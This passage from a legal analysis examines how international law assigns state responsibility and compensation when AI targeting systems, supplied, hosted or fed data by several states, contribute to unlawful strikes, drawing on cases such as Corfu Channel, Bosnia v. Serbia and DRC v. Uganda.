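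The British government's strongest practical argument about the F-35 was that it could not cut off one customer alone. That argument would be much weaker for a cloud service, since the provider can usually close a single account, or for a data feed, since an intelligence service can stop sending to one ally. If B's company has already delivered a model that runs on A's computers, B can only withhold the next version. B could face the same problem as Britain if a whole alliance used one targeting platform and B could not withdraw its model from A without withdrawing it from everyone.

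An AI component may also be easier to trace than a spare part from the pool, which could have come from any of several countries. If A keeps proper logs, they will show which version of which model nominated a building and which data the model used.

### The Ramstein judgment

Drone operators in the United States send signals by cable to Ramstein, an American air base in south-western Germany, where a satellite station relays them to aircraft over countries such as Yemen. The United States confirmed this to the German government in 2016. Two Yemenis who lost relatives in a 2012 American drone strike asked the German courts to make the German government act.

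In 2019 a higher administrative court in Münster ordered the government to check whether the strikes complied with international law and, if necessary, to press the United States to comply. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that decision in 2020. On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the Yemenis' complaint but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. The duty becomes specific if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate international law.

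The complaint failed because the judges did not find a serious risk of systematic violations. They gave the German government considerable room to assess the legality of an ally's operations and did not think the United States used untenable criteria to distinguish military targets from civilians.

The judgment rests on the duties of protection in Germany's constitution, so it did not decide whether Germany had assisted the United States under Article 16. The constitutional duty concerns what Germany must do about a serious risk, while Article 16 concerns help that a state has knowingly given to an actual violation.

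Even so, the relay station is the closest of these examples to a cloud service, because the data pass through equipment on the host state's territory while another state conducts the attack. If C had a similar constitution, a single mistaken strike would not require C to act, but evidence that A regularly approved targets without checking them might. If a private company ran the servers under an ordinary commercial lease, the connection to C's authority would be weaker than in Germany, where Ramstein operates under agreements between governments. D's connection would be much stronger, because its own intelligence service sends the data. B's connection might depend on whether its officials had licensed the model.

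### States B, C and D before and after the errors become public

Suppose that three months into the war, a UN commission of inquiry publishes a detailed report. It finds that A's officers approve most nominations within seconds and that A has repeatedly hit homes and clinics as a result. A makes no changes, and the following week it bombs another clinic.

| State | Strikes before the report | Strikes after the report |
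|---|---|---|
| B, where the model's maker is based | No case if the company acted alone, and a weak one if B licensed the model without knowing of the violations | Still no case if the company acts alone, but an arguable one if B renews the licence |
| C, where the servers run | No case, because C gave A no help of its own | Probably no case, unless C's government provides the computing |
| D, which sends location data | D gave help, but E would need other evidence of what it knew | A strong case if D goes on sending data for strikes |

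The report weakens both A's defence and the other states' claims of ignorance. If A has read that its officers do not check targets and has changed nothing, it can no longer call its mistakes reasonable. It is therefore easier to prove that A broke the law and that a helper knew. A report that described only the system's errors would be much weaker evidence, because it would not show that A had broken the law.

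B's position depends on what its officials do next. If the company keeps sending updates and needs no new permission, B has still given no help, even if its officials have read the report. If a minister renews the export licence, E can point to an official act by a state that knew what A was doing. B might reply that the new version was meant to reduce the errors, which would be a good answer if B had also made the licence conditional on proper checks. But a better model does not make it lawful for A's officers to approve targets without reviewing them.

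C would be in a different position if it had offered A a government data centre for the war. The Commission's commentary cites the American raid on Libya in 1986, when the United Kingdom let the aircraft take off from British bases. Libya held the United Kingdom partly responsible, and Britain argued that the raid was lawful self-defence but did not deny that it had helped. A government that opens its own data centre to A's targeting system similarly gives A the use of a facility. C has only allowed a company to do business, which the report does not treat as assistance. To hold C responsible, E would need to rely on a duty to prevent harm.

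D faces the greatest risk of responsibility under Article 16. Its intelligence service is a state organ, the coordinates contribute directly to the strikes, and after the report D can hardly claim not to know how A uses them. D could limit its help to data unrelated to choosing targets, such as warnings of incoming missiles, or require A to confirm each location independently. Moynihan notes that stopping assistance when circumstances change does not imply responsibility for earlier assistance, so D could suspend the feed without admitting such responsibility.

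The article is much less useful against D for the original strike, which used the old data. D's service may have been careless in sending a location it had not checked for years, but the article requires knowledge. If D did not know the data were out of date, it did not knowingly assist an attack on civilians, even though its error helped to cause one.

The result is stranger if D knew the building was now a clinic but marked it as a recently confirmed barracks. A's officers would have good reason to believe D. On Milanovic's and Pacholska's reading, A did not breach the rule of distinction, so there may be no wrongful act for D to have assisted, and D would escape Article 16 because it had deceived A successfully. On Gaeta's reading, A's attack could be a breach despite the mistake, and D could be responsible for knowingly assisting it. If Milanovic and Pacholska are right, the gap comes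 from the rule itself, and E would have to show that D had broken an obligation of its own.

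## What supplier and host states must do to prevent harm

State E cannot use Article 16 against State B if a company in B sold the model and B's government did nothing to help. But E can still argue that B should have acted to prevent the harm. B would then answer for its own failure to act, so E would not have to attribute the company's conduct to B. The standard, called due diligence, requires a state to take reasonable measures to prevent harm by others. What is reasonable depends on what the state knew or should have known and what it could do.

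A state's carelessness breaches international law only if the law required that state to take care in the situation. E must therefore identify a duty that B or C owed before arguing that either state failed to meet it.

### Knowledge, influence and regulation

The best-known source of the test is *Corfu Channel*. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The judges never established who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible for failing to warn of them. They also said that states have a general duty not to knowingly let others use their territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

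UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that it could prevent or reduce that harm by taking reasonable action. Control of the territory does not by itself prove that the state knew. The judges inferred Albania's knowledge partly from the close watch it kept on the strait, since its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines.

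*Bosnia v. Serbia* shows how a duty to prevent harm can extend beyond a state's territory. The International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, even though the Court did not attribute the massacre to Serbia. A state must use all means reasonably available to it, which depend on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. That capacity depends partly on the state's distance from the events and its political and other links with those people. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A state that does nothing cannot defend itself by arguing that its efforts would have failed. The Court limited this reasoning to genocide, however, so applying it to other violations is an argument by analogy.

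The International Court of Justice gave its fullest account of due diligence in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Customary law requires states to prevent significant harm to the environment, which means having laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover both public bodies and private companies. A state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory measures needed to limit private companies' emissions, as a passage quoted in ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) confirms. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* infers that the conduct of private actors affects both what states must do and whether they have done it.

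Under the Court's account of what is reasonable, states must take more care as harm becomes more probable or more serious, and rich states must do more than poor ones. If readily available technology can reduce a risk, the Court expects states to use it. States must also look for the information they need to assess the risk, and may not ignore plausible signs of danger. But a state is not responsible merely because harm occurred despite its efforts.

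This test would help E because, unlike Article 16, it would oblige B to find out about serious risks. The Court also accepted that a risk may come from the combined effect of many states' and companies' activities, even if nobody can identify each state's share. An AI system with several suppliers is only partly similar, because greenhouse gases from every country mix in the same atmosphere, while a strike happens only if A decides to attack.

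### The International Law Commission's unfinished work

Lawyers disagree on how much of this test applies outside environmental law. The International Law Commission began work on the question in 2025 and chose one of its members, Penelope Ridings, to lead it. Her first report, from March 2026, surveyed the use of due diligence since the late nineteenth century and identified questions for later reports.

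Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, urged fellow Commission members to be careful about using environmental law as a template. It has the most detailed rules, but some may be too closely tied to their subject to work elsewhere. He noted that the International Law Association had closed its own study group on due diligence because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields. He also asked the Commission to clarify how due diligence relates to Article 16, a question he said directly affects arms transfers.

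The International Law Commission's official project guide, *Due diligence in international law*, listed no draft rules in May 2026 and described the outcome as "work in progress". Ridings writes on her web page, *International Law Commission*, that the UN General Assembly's legal committee would discuss the first report from 26 October, and that states had been asked for examples of their practice for the second report. E therefore has no agreed general text to rely on and must look for duties in particular treaties.

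### Influencing other states under Common Article 1

E's most direct argument relies on Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, in which states promise to "ensure respect" for the Conventions. Lawyers disagree about whether this promise covers only a state's own forces or also requires the state to try to make other states comply.

Boutin thinks that the promise to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, in their common Article 1, arguably forbids a state to assist other states' violations and requires it to seek their compliance. She also thinks that the promise covers violations that a state should have known about, unlike Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Her example is a coalition in which one member keeps using an AI system that produces biased results, and the others let it continue although they know about the problem.

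The International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position in its 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention, calling on states to do everything reasonably in their power to prevent and end violations by others. The International Court of Justice also read the duty broadly in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, holding that every party to the Fourth Geneva Convention must ensure compliance, even if it is not fighting in the conflict. In April 2024, the Court refused Nicaragua's request for emergency orders against Germany but reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to warring parties.

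Opponents of the wider duty argue from the text's history that its drafters in 1949 mainly wanted governments to secure obedience from their own forces and populations. Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts, two American specialists in the law of war, defended this narrower reading in 2020. The United States also rejects the wider duty. Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that his government encourages other countries to obey the law of war as a matter of policy, not because Common Article 1 requires it.

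The wider reading has strong support from the Court, but neither the 2004 opinion nor the 2024 order settled what a supplier state must do in practice. If the duty exists, B might have to raise A's unchecked approvals with A's government, or stop the company's updates until A's officers resume checking. B would not have to guarantee that A complied. The American position is especially important because many suppliers are American.

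### The Arms Trade Treaty and software

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, regulates international transfers of conventional arms. China joined in 2020, but the United States and Russia are not parties. Articles 6 and 7 set the main limits on exports.

Article 6 prohibits a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the items for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilians. Knowing that A's system has a 2% error rate would not be enough, because a mistaken attack may not be one of those crimes.

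If Article 6 does not prohibit the export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the recipient could use the items to commit or facilitate a serious violation of IHL or human rights law. The state must consider ways to reduce the risk, such as conditions on use, and refuse the export if an "overriding" risk remains. Article 7 therefore requires B to investigate, which Article 16 does not. But if new information emerges after B has granted a licence, the treaty only encourages B to reassess the licence.

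The Arms Trade Treaty was written for weapons and their physical parts. It covers eight categories of weapons, including combat aircraft, warships and missiles. Article 4 extends Articles 6 and 7 to parts and components exported in a form that makes it possible to assemble one of those weapons. The treaty does not mention software or model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 states coordinate their export controls, lists military software but is not a treaty.

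Boutin writes that AI technologies for use in weapons arguably fall under the rules on parts and components. Her argument is stronger for a model inside a missile than for one that only recommends targets.

| What the company in B supplies | Does the treaty cover it? |
|---|---|
| A complete missile that uses the model to find its target | Yes |
| A guidance unit containing the model, in a kit for assembling the missile | Probably, under Article 4 |
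| The model's weights, as a file for A's decision-support system | Doubtful, because the system is not one of the listed weapons |
| Remote access to a model that runs on servers in B | Probably not, because A receives only the model's answers |

B could close this gap by covering weights and remote access in its own export law. The treaty encourages its parties to apply it to the widest possible range of arms, but E could not hold B responsible under the treaty merely for doing no more than the text requires.

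### Human rights and victims abroad

Human rights law gives states a clearer duty to regulate companies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its parties to take the necessary steps to secure the rights it protects, including the right to life. Boutin applies this duty to the regulation of companies that develop military AI and those whose ordinary products also have military uses. She thinks states must introduce new regulation where existing law does not prevent such companies from causing infringements of these rights.

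*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that the right to life requires states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, even though nobody knows how probable that is. The argument depends on treating precaution as a general principle of international law, which other lawyers dispute. E would not need to rely on that principle, because A's tests already measured the danger from the targeting system.

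The families' main problem is that they live in E. Human rights treaties generally protect people within a state's jurisdiction, and B controls neither the families nor the place where they live. But B controls the company, so the outcome depends on whether jurisdiction over the company's activity is enough.

Oyarzábal reports that human rights bodies increasingly require states to regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concluded that states must regulate corporate activities on their territory that have a "direct and reasonably foreseeable" impact on the right to life abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar approach to environmental harm in 2017.

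The European Court of Human Rights has been much more restrictive. In 2001 it held that people killed in NATO's bombing of Belgrade were not within the attacking states' jurisdiction. In 2024 it rejected a claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over their emissions, because causing harm abroad did not by itself establish jurisdiction. The United States denies that the Covenant applies outside its territory. The International Court of Justice confirmed in its climate opinion that the Covenant can apply abroad, but declined to determine when a state exercises jurisdiction there.

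Even under the UN committee's approach, B could argue that the model affected the families only indirectly, because A's officers approved the target. That argument would be weaker if B knew that the officers approved almost every target the model nominated.

### Foreign computers in Russian drones

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said that the V2U, a Russian attack drone, could search for and select targets by itself. The drone's computer was a Chinese-made Leetop A203 with a Jetson Orin module from the American company Nvidia. The agency has also reported finding small computers from the British brand Raspberry Pi in Russia's long-range Geran drones, though these alone do not show that the drones use AI.

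Nvidia's Jetson is a small, low-power computer for running AI models. Engineers use it in delivery robots and factory cameras, and students can buy it too. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in 2022, but a reseller in a third country can buy Jetson modules and ship them there. A thousand modules would fit in a few boxes, and each drone may need only one.

Exporters could have vetted their distributors, investigated sudden increases in orders, and recorded the serial numbers of the parts they sold to each reseller. Since March 2024 the European Union has required its exporters of certain sensitive goods, including many electronic parts, to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries. A dishonest reseller can ignore the clause, but serial number records would let a government trace a module recovered from a drone to whoever sold it.

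It is harder to show that international law required these measures. The Arms Trade Treaty does not clearly cover a general-purpose computer, and the United States is not bound by it. The Fifth Hague Convention of 1907, part of the older law of neutrality, does not require a neutral state to stop private companies from exporting arms, let alone computers, to a warring party. Ukraine's best argument therefore rests on Common Article 1, but it depends on the wider reading that the United States rejects.

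On that reading, China would have to do more than the United States under the test from *Bosnia v. Serbia*, because China has closer political and economic links with Russia and the company that assembled the drone's computer is Chinese. Ukraine's report also makes it harder for either government to claim that it did not know about the route. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and a module found in a wreck does not show when it left the factory, who shipped it or whether the drone was attacking civilians. Ukraine would need evidence of those facts to connect a supplier state's failure to a particular violation.

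### The data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates

The Amazon data centres that Iran struck in 2026 provided a wide range of civilian services, as SIPRI points out. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, calls the attacks the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure and notes that the buildings served customers "across the geopolitical spectrum". The strikes raised the question of when a data centre becomes a lawful target, which is separate from what its host state must do about the computing done inside it.

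Maven runs on Amazon Web Services, but that does not show that any of its work took place in Bahrain or the United Arab Emirates. Amazon operates separate cloud regions for classified American work. A customer's data can also move between countries without any equipment crossing a border.

A host government can see the building, the imported processors and the electricity use, but it can learn little from them about what the processors are doing. Electricity readings do not show whether the processors are analysing medical scans or satellite images. The cloud company knows who pays for an account, but encryption may prevent it from reading the customer's data. Under *Corfu Channel*, the presence of the servers on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knew how they were being used.

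According to UNIDIR, a UN expert group agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow wrongful acts using information technology from their territory. Another group added in 2021 that a state has knowledge if it is aware of such an act or has been "notified in good faith". The state should then take reasonable steps to investigate and stop the act, but does not have to monitor everything on its networks. These norms are voluntary, and the groups mostly had cyberattacks in mind, not software that selects targets for bombs.

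*The Obligation Within the Obligation* (Okwori, 2026) argues that states cannot prevent cyber harm unless they have a duty to monitor their networks. Okwori acknowledges concerns about privacy and states' capacity, and reports that Israel, Canada and the United Kingdom treat even the basic duty to prevent cyber harm as voluntary. Requiring an ordinary cloud service to inspect every customer's computing would be excessive, because it would expose hospitals' and banks' confidential data, and encryption might still hide the military work.

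A government could learn more without reading anyone's data by requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report large contracts with foreign armed forces. The United Kingdom designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) explains that such designations can require operators to reduce risks and notify the authorities. Those rules mainly protect data centres from threats, but a government could use similar reporting to identify military customers. Gupta would also separate military from civilian computing, which would make military use easier to identify and might protect civilian services from attack.

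The cloud company's home state may be able to learn more about how its servers are used than the host state can. Gupta notes that the US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. If the servers belong to an American company, the United States may have more power than Bahrain to investigate their use.

Under the Fifth Hague Convention, a neutral state does not have to stop a warring party from using ordinary telegraph or telephone lines on its territory, provided that any restrictions apply equally to both sides. But it must not allow a warring party to set up its own military communications station there. By analogy, a neutral state could much more easily defend letting A's army rent space in a public cloud than hosting a closed data centre for that army. The analogy is imperfect because a data centre can help to choose the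 target, whereas a telegraph line carries an order that somebody has already written.

### What States B and C should have done

In the version with the secret update, E's best argument is that B should have required companies to notify military customers before changing a targeting model. Such a rule would have imposed very little burden, and with notice A could have paused the system or tested the new version. The climate opinion supports this kind of regulation by analogy, but no treaty specifically requires it. E would have to base the duty on Common Article 1 or human rights law, and B could contest both.

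B's position weakens after the UN commission reports that A's officers approve targets within seconds. If B's company still supplies updates, B can use them to influence A. Governments have used such power over suppliers before. Gupta describes how the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. B could ask or order its company to suspend updates, although that might leave A using an older and less accurate version. Insisting that A restore its checks would be safer for civilians, if A agreed.

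C bears little responsibility until it learns that the targeting system runs on its territory. Even if the UN report proves that A is breaking the law, it may not identify the servers. E could inform C by sending it a letter that names the data centre and includes evidence that A uses it. C would then have to take the warning seriously, and could ask the cloud company to confirm who the customer is without anyone reading the customer's data.

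If the company confirmed E's information, C would have knowledge and the means to act. C could order the company to close the account, or give A a short deadline to show that its officers check targets. If the reasoning in *Bosnia v. Serbia* applies, C could not excuse doing nothing by arguing that A would move the system to another country within hours. But if C closed the account and A then moved the system, C would have met its duty even though the attacks continued.

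What C must do also depends on its resources. A small state may have no specialists who understand cloud computing, and closing a large customer's account could threaten an important investment. Such a state could ask other governments for technical help, but could not ignore E's letter indefinitely. A wealthy state with its own cyber agency would have less excuse for a slow investigation.

Both claims become harder if A's original strike was an honest and reasonable mistake that broke no rule. *Corfu Channel* concerns acts contrary to another state's rights, so E could not easily argue that C had allowed such an act. A human rights claim might survive because it concerns B's or C's failure to protect people from a foreseeable danger to life, but E would still have to show that this duty covers victims abroad, which is disputed.

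### Models that anyone can download

Suppose A had downloaded a model that a company in B published for anyone to use, instead of buying one from the company. A then trained it further on military images and ran it on its own computers. The company might not know that A was using the model, and it could not correct A's copy after a bad strike. B would have no contract or account to suspend.

B would have the most influence before the company published the model. It could require the company to test whether the model was especially useful for targeting, or to withhold a version with dangerous abilities. After publication, B could order the company to remove the file from its website, but copies would remain elsewhere. Due diligence requires only what a state can reasonably do, so B's duty would largely concern the decision to allow publication.

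The risk may be very general at that time. A model that recognises vehicles can help manage traffic or find an army's lorries, and the developer may have no reason to expect an unlawful attack. A duty to prevent every possible military misuse would stop the publication of many useful models. E would have a much stronger case if the company had published a model designed to identify people for attack, and B had ignored tests showing that the model often mistook civilians for fighters.

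Licence terms offer little protection. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had used Meta's downloadable Llama model to build a military intelligence tool. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company called this use unauthorised, but it had already released the model.

Export controls have the same difficulty. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone could download. In May, before companies had to comply with its main requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would abandon the rule. Once a model is public, A can do more than any other state to prevent harm, because it chooses whether to use the model for targeting and can test it before any attack.

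## How responsibility and compensation are divided among several states

More than one state may have broken the law over the same strike. For example, when State A bombed the clinic a week after the UN commission's report, its officers had not checked the target, State D had sent the coordinates despite the report, and State B had never required its companies to give notice of updates to targeting models. This example assumes that a court finds all three states at fault and that State E's loss is $10 million for the building, the equipment, the dead and the injured.

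Existing law is fairly clear about what A owes. It is much less clear about B and D.

### One wrongful act by several states

Article 47 of the Articles applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. E may bring a claim against each of them, and no state is less responsible because others are responsible too. The International Law Commission gives the examples of two states that carry out a whole operation together and two states that act through a common organ. If A and D had run a joint targeting team and the team had approved the clinic as a target, the approval would be an act of both states.

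E cannot collect more than it lost. A court could order A and D to pay $10 million each, but once A had paid in full, D would owe E nothing. A might then ask D to contribute. Article 47 preserves any right A has to contribution but does not create one, and the Commission thought the law should sometimes refuse such a claim.

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer. Many national legal systems have this rule, as does the Space Liability Convention. The Commission wrote that a victim can hold each state responsible for the whole of a truly joint operation, but it declined to recognise joint and several liability as a general rule.

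Nauru, a Pacific island that Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had administered together, sued Australia alone over land ruined by phosphate mining. In 1992 the International Court of Justice let the case proceed without the other two states, but left open whether Australia would owe compensation for all of the damage or only part. Australia then settled for the full amount of the claim, and the other two governments later contributed. The settlement shows that recovery from one state can work in practice, but Australia never accepted that the law required it to pay.

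### Separate wrongs that cause one loss

States A, B and D did different things, so Article 47 does not cover their case. The Commission would judge each state by its own conduct and obligations.

Even so, A would probably owe the whole $10 million. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania had to pay Britain's entire claim because it had failed to warn of the mines, although Yugoslavia appears to have laid them. The Commission concluded from cases like this that a state does not owe less because something else also caused the harm, unless the victim was partly to blame. A state avoids paying for part of a loss only if somebody can show that its conduct did not cause that part.

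An arbitral tribunal went further in the *Zafiro* case of 1925. The Chinese crew of an American naval supply ship and Filipino insurgents had both looted British property in the Philippines, and nobody could establish who had taken what. The tribunal made the United States pay for all the damage, but without interest, because others had clearly done a considerable part of it. On that approach, A could not reduce E's compensation by arguing that the first error was in the software.

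The loss must still not be too remote from the wrongful act. The Commission found no single test for remoteness. Tribunals have asked whether the harm was direct or foreseeable, and it can also matter whether officials caused it deliberately. Remoteness is a small problem for a claim against A, whose aircraft dropped the bomb, but a much larger one for a claim against B, because the company's choices, A's purchase and the officers' approval all came between B's weak regulation and the explosion.

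### What an assisting state owes

The compensation D owes under Article 16 depends on how much difference its help made. If A could not have hit the clinic without D's coordinates, the Commission would accept that both states caused the injury, and D might owe the full $10 million. If A's own drones had already found the building and A would clearly have bombed it anyway, D would not have to compensate E for the strike, but it would still have acted unlawfully and would have to stop sending the data.

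Most real cases probably fall between these two. The Commission wrote only that the assisting state should pay for the consequences of its own conduct, and gave no method for calculating them. By contrast, a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act is responsible for the act itself under Article 17.

### The 2020 Guiding Principles

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) sets out 15 principles intended to supply the missing rules on shared responsibility. The principles are not binding, because the drafters, who included Bérénice Boutin, were international lawyers writing in a private capacity.

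The principles deal with "indivisible" injuries, where a factual test of causation cannot separate one state's contribution from another's. Sometimes each contribution would have been enough to cause the injury alone. The principles give the example of the United States and Iraq bombing the same hospital in Syria at the same moment. In other cases, the contributions caused the injury only in combination. The bombing of E's clinic is of this second kind if the faulty model, D's coordinates and the officers' failure to check were all necessary for it to happen.

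Under Principle 10, each state that wrongfully contributed to an indivisible injury owes full reparation, unless its contribution was negligible. Minor logistical support for a major operation might be negligible. E could therefore claim $10 million from A, D or perhaps B, and the state that paid could recover shares from the others.

The drafters mainly argue that victims can rarely bring every wrongdoer before a court, and should not lose compensation because they cannot prove how much damage each one did. The drafters also expect the rule to encourage states to agree on their shares in advance. An intelligence-sharing agreement between A and D could easily set those shares.

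The weakness of the principles is their legal basis. Nollkaemper and colleagues present them as interpretations of existing rules, but concede that the Commission has not clearly recognised a right to claim full compensation from each state. Where several contributions together caused the injury and none would have been enough alone, they rely partly on the need to protect victims. They would also hold a state responsible for assistance if it "should have known" the circumstances, a standard that the Netherlands proposed for Article 16 but the Commission did not adopt.

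Some of their precedents are equally good support for dividing compensation among those responsible. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Belgium and Greece to pay separate sums to an asylum seeker whom Belgium had sent back to inhumane detention in Greece. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands liable for denying men sheltering in a UN compound at Srebrenica a 10% chance of escaping their killers. The Netherlands owed the relatives a tenth of their loss, even though no other wrongdoer was paying the rest.

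Murray (2021), in *Liability In Solidum in the Law of International Responsibility*, reports that commentators generally advise against importing joint and several liability from national law into international law. Nollkaemper himself calls such liability controversial in *Unravelling a paradox of shared responsibility*, and observes that international courts rarely apply even the better-established rules on shared responsibility. Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, argues by contrast, from the perspective of the developing world, that the principles are too limited because their drafters failed to challenge the Commission's Articles. Columbia Law School's *Shared blame, shared bill?* (2025), a blog post about climate damage, still describes the division of responsibility among several contributors as unresolved. Principle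 10 would be a good rule for E, but E could not count on a court to apply it.

### Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 February 2022* shows how the Court handles compensation for a war with many participants. Ugandan forces fought unlawfully in Congo from 1998 to 2003, alongside or against other armies and numerous rebel groups. The Court held Uganda responsible in 2005 and decided in 2022 what it owed.

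Congo had to show a "sufficiently direct and certain" causal link between Uganda's wrongful acts and each kind of damage, but the judges applied this test differently depending on where the damage occurred. Uganda had occupied the district of Ituri, so it had a duty to prevent abuses by others there. It therefore had to pay for damage in Ituri, even damage done by rebels acting on their own, unless it could prove that its own failures had not caused the damage. Elsewhere, the rebels' conduct was not attributable to Uganda, and Congo had to prove that Ugandan support had caused the harm.

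The closest case to E's problem is the fighting between Ugandan and Rwandan troops in the city of Kisangani, which destroyed more than 400 homes in June 2000 alone. Congo wanted Uganda to pay for all the damage in the city, while Uganda accepted responsibility only for what its own forces had done. The International Court of Justice agreed with Uganda in principle, because the two armies had acted independently. But it had too little evidence to work out Uganda's share, so it took the damage into account in a lump sum. The court did not specify how much of that sum was for Kisangani.

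For some other damage, Congo had asked for 45% of the total, to match the share of its territory under Ugandan influence. The judges found no basis for this in law or in fact. By the same reasoning, supplying one of a targeting system's 179 data sources does not mean that an ally owes 1/179 of the loss from a bad strike.

The judges also said, citing *Corfu Channel*, that one actor may sometimes have to pay for all of an injury with several causes. In other situations, they said, a court should divide the responsibility, but they did not explain how to tell these situations apart. Judging by Kisangani, it seems to matter whether each state did its own separate damage, even if nobody can now prove which state did which damage. A single bomb that needed contributions from A and D looks more like *Corfu Channel*.

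The Court awarded Congo $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. Uganda was to pay the $325 million in five yearly instalments, the last due on 1 September 2026, according to Ventura in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. Congo won less than 3% of the $13.48 billion it had claimed, according to *The International Court of Justice's 2022 Reparations Judgment in DRC v Uganda*. Much of the difference came from poor evidence. The judges did not require proof of every damaged building, but they rejected large claims that Congo's government could have documented from its own files.

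### Dividing the $10 million

E's prospects depend heavily on which approach a court adopts, especially if A refuses to pay.

| Approach | What E can claim | What E receives if A does not pay | Support in present law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pays for everything | $10 million from A | Nothing | Strong |
| Each state owes the whole loss | $10 million from A, B or D, but no more in total | $10 million | Good for one joint act, uncertain for separate wrongs |
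| Each state pays a share | For example, $7 million from A, $2 million from D and $1 million from B | $3 million | Possible, but with no agreed method |
| Each state pays for the loss its own wrong caused | For example, $10 million from A, of which D also owes $2 million, and nothing from B | $2 million | Strong where E can separate the losses |

Percentages are hard to justify for an AI system because its failures depend on one another. Suppose the update had raised the model's daily errors from 20 to 90 without removing any of the old ones. About 78% of the errors would not have occurred without the update, and officers who checked properly would have caught 75% of all the errors. A court cannot assign 78% of the blame to the update and 75% to the officers, because that adds up to 153%. Both figures are correct, since the same strike may have required both failures. Any split that adds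 up to 100% must therefore rest on something else, such as how serious each state's fault was.

The table's last row applies when D's help had a limited effect. Suppose A had found the clinic with its own drones, but a second bomb destroyed a $2 million ambulance garage that A could not have located without D's help. A would owe E compensation for both buildings, and D would owe E compensation only for the garage.

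B might owe nothing even if it broke the law. In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the International Court of Justice awarded no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent genocide, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have prevented the massacre. The court refused to let Uganda use this reasoning for Ituri because Uganda occupied it. B occupied nothing, so it could argue that A's officers would have approved the clinic as a target even if the company had warned them about the update. If that argument succeeded, E would obtain a finding that B had acted unlawfully but no compensation. A court willing to follow the Dutch judges might instead estimate the chance that a warning would have prevented the strike and award compensation in proportion, so that B would owe $1 million for a 10% chance.

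### When NATO buys the system

An international organisation can also acquire a targeting system. On 25 March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed the purchase of a version of Maven from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. The purchase took six months from when the requirement was set out. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) lists targeting among the system's uses. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that NATO has installed the system at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands.

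NATO has its own legal personality, so the purchase was NATO's act and did not automatically become an act of all 32 members. The International Law Commission's 2011 Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations cover such acts. They largely copy the 2001 Articles but rest on much less practice, so a court has less reason to treat them as customary law.

Suppose NATO staff used the system to select a building, and a member state's aircraft bombed it. Members usually give the alliance operational control of their forces for a mission but keep other powers, including discipline. Under Article 7 of the 2011 Articles, the conduct of forces a state lends to an organisation counts as the organisation's own if the organisation has effective control of that conduct. Nollkaemper and colleagues think a peacekeeper's conduct can be attributable to both the UN and the soldier's own state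 when both exercised control. By the same reasoning, the bombing could be an act of both NATO and the member state. The victim's state could then pursue either under Article 48, but again could not recover twice.

If only the member controlled the attack, NATO might still be responsible under Article 14 for assisting it. Article 14 resembles Article 16 of the 2001 Articles, and lawyers have little experience with it. *Responsibility of the United Nations During Stabilization Operations* (2023) considers whether Article 14 could make the UN responsible for supporting host states and sharing intelligence, and describes itself as the first legal study of those activities.

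Breach may be harder to establish than attribution. NATO is not a party to the Geneva Conventions or Additional Protocol I. Customary rules such as distinction can bind it, but the Protocol's duty to review new weapons binds only the states that ratified it. If NATO fielded the software after careless tests, a claimant might have a stronger claim against a member state whose officers used it without a review of their own.

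Serbia sued ten NATO members at the International Court of Justice over the alliance's 1999 bombing campaign. It argued that they were jointly and severally responsible for the actions of NATO's command structure. The court never ruled on this argument because it lacked jurisdiction.

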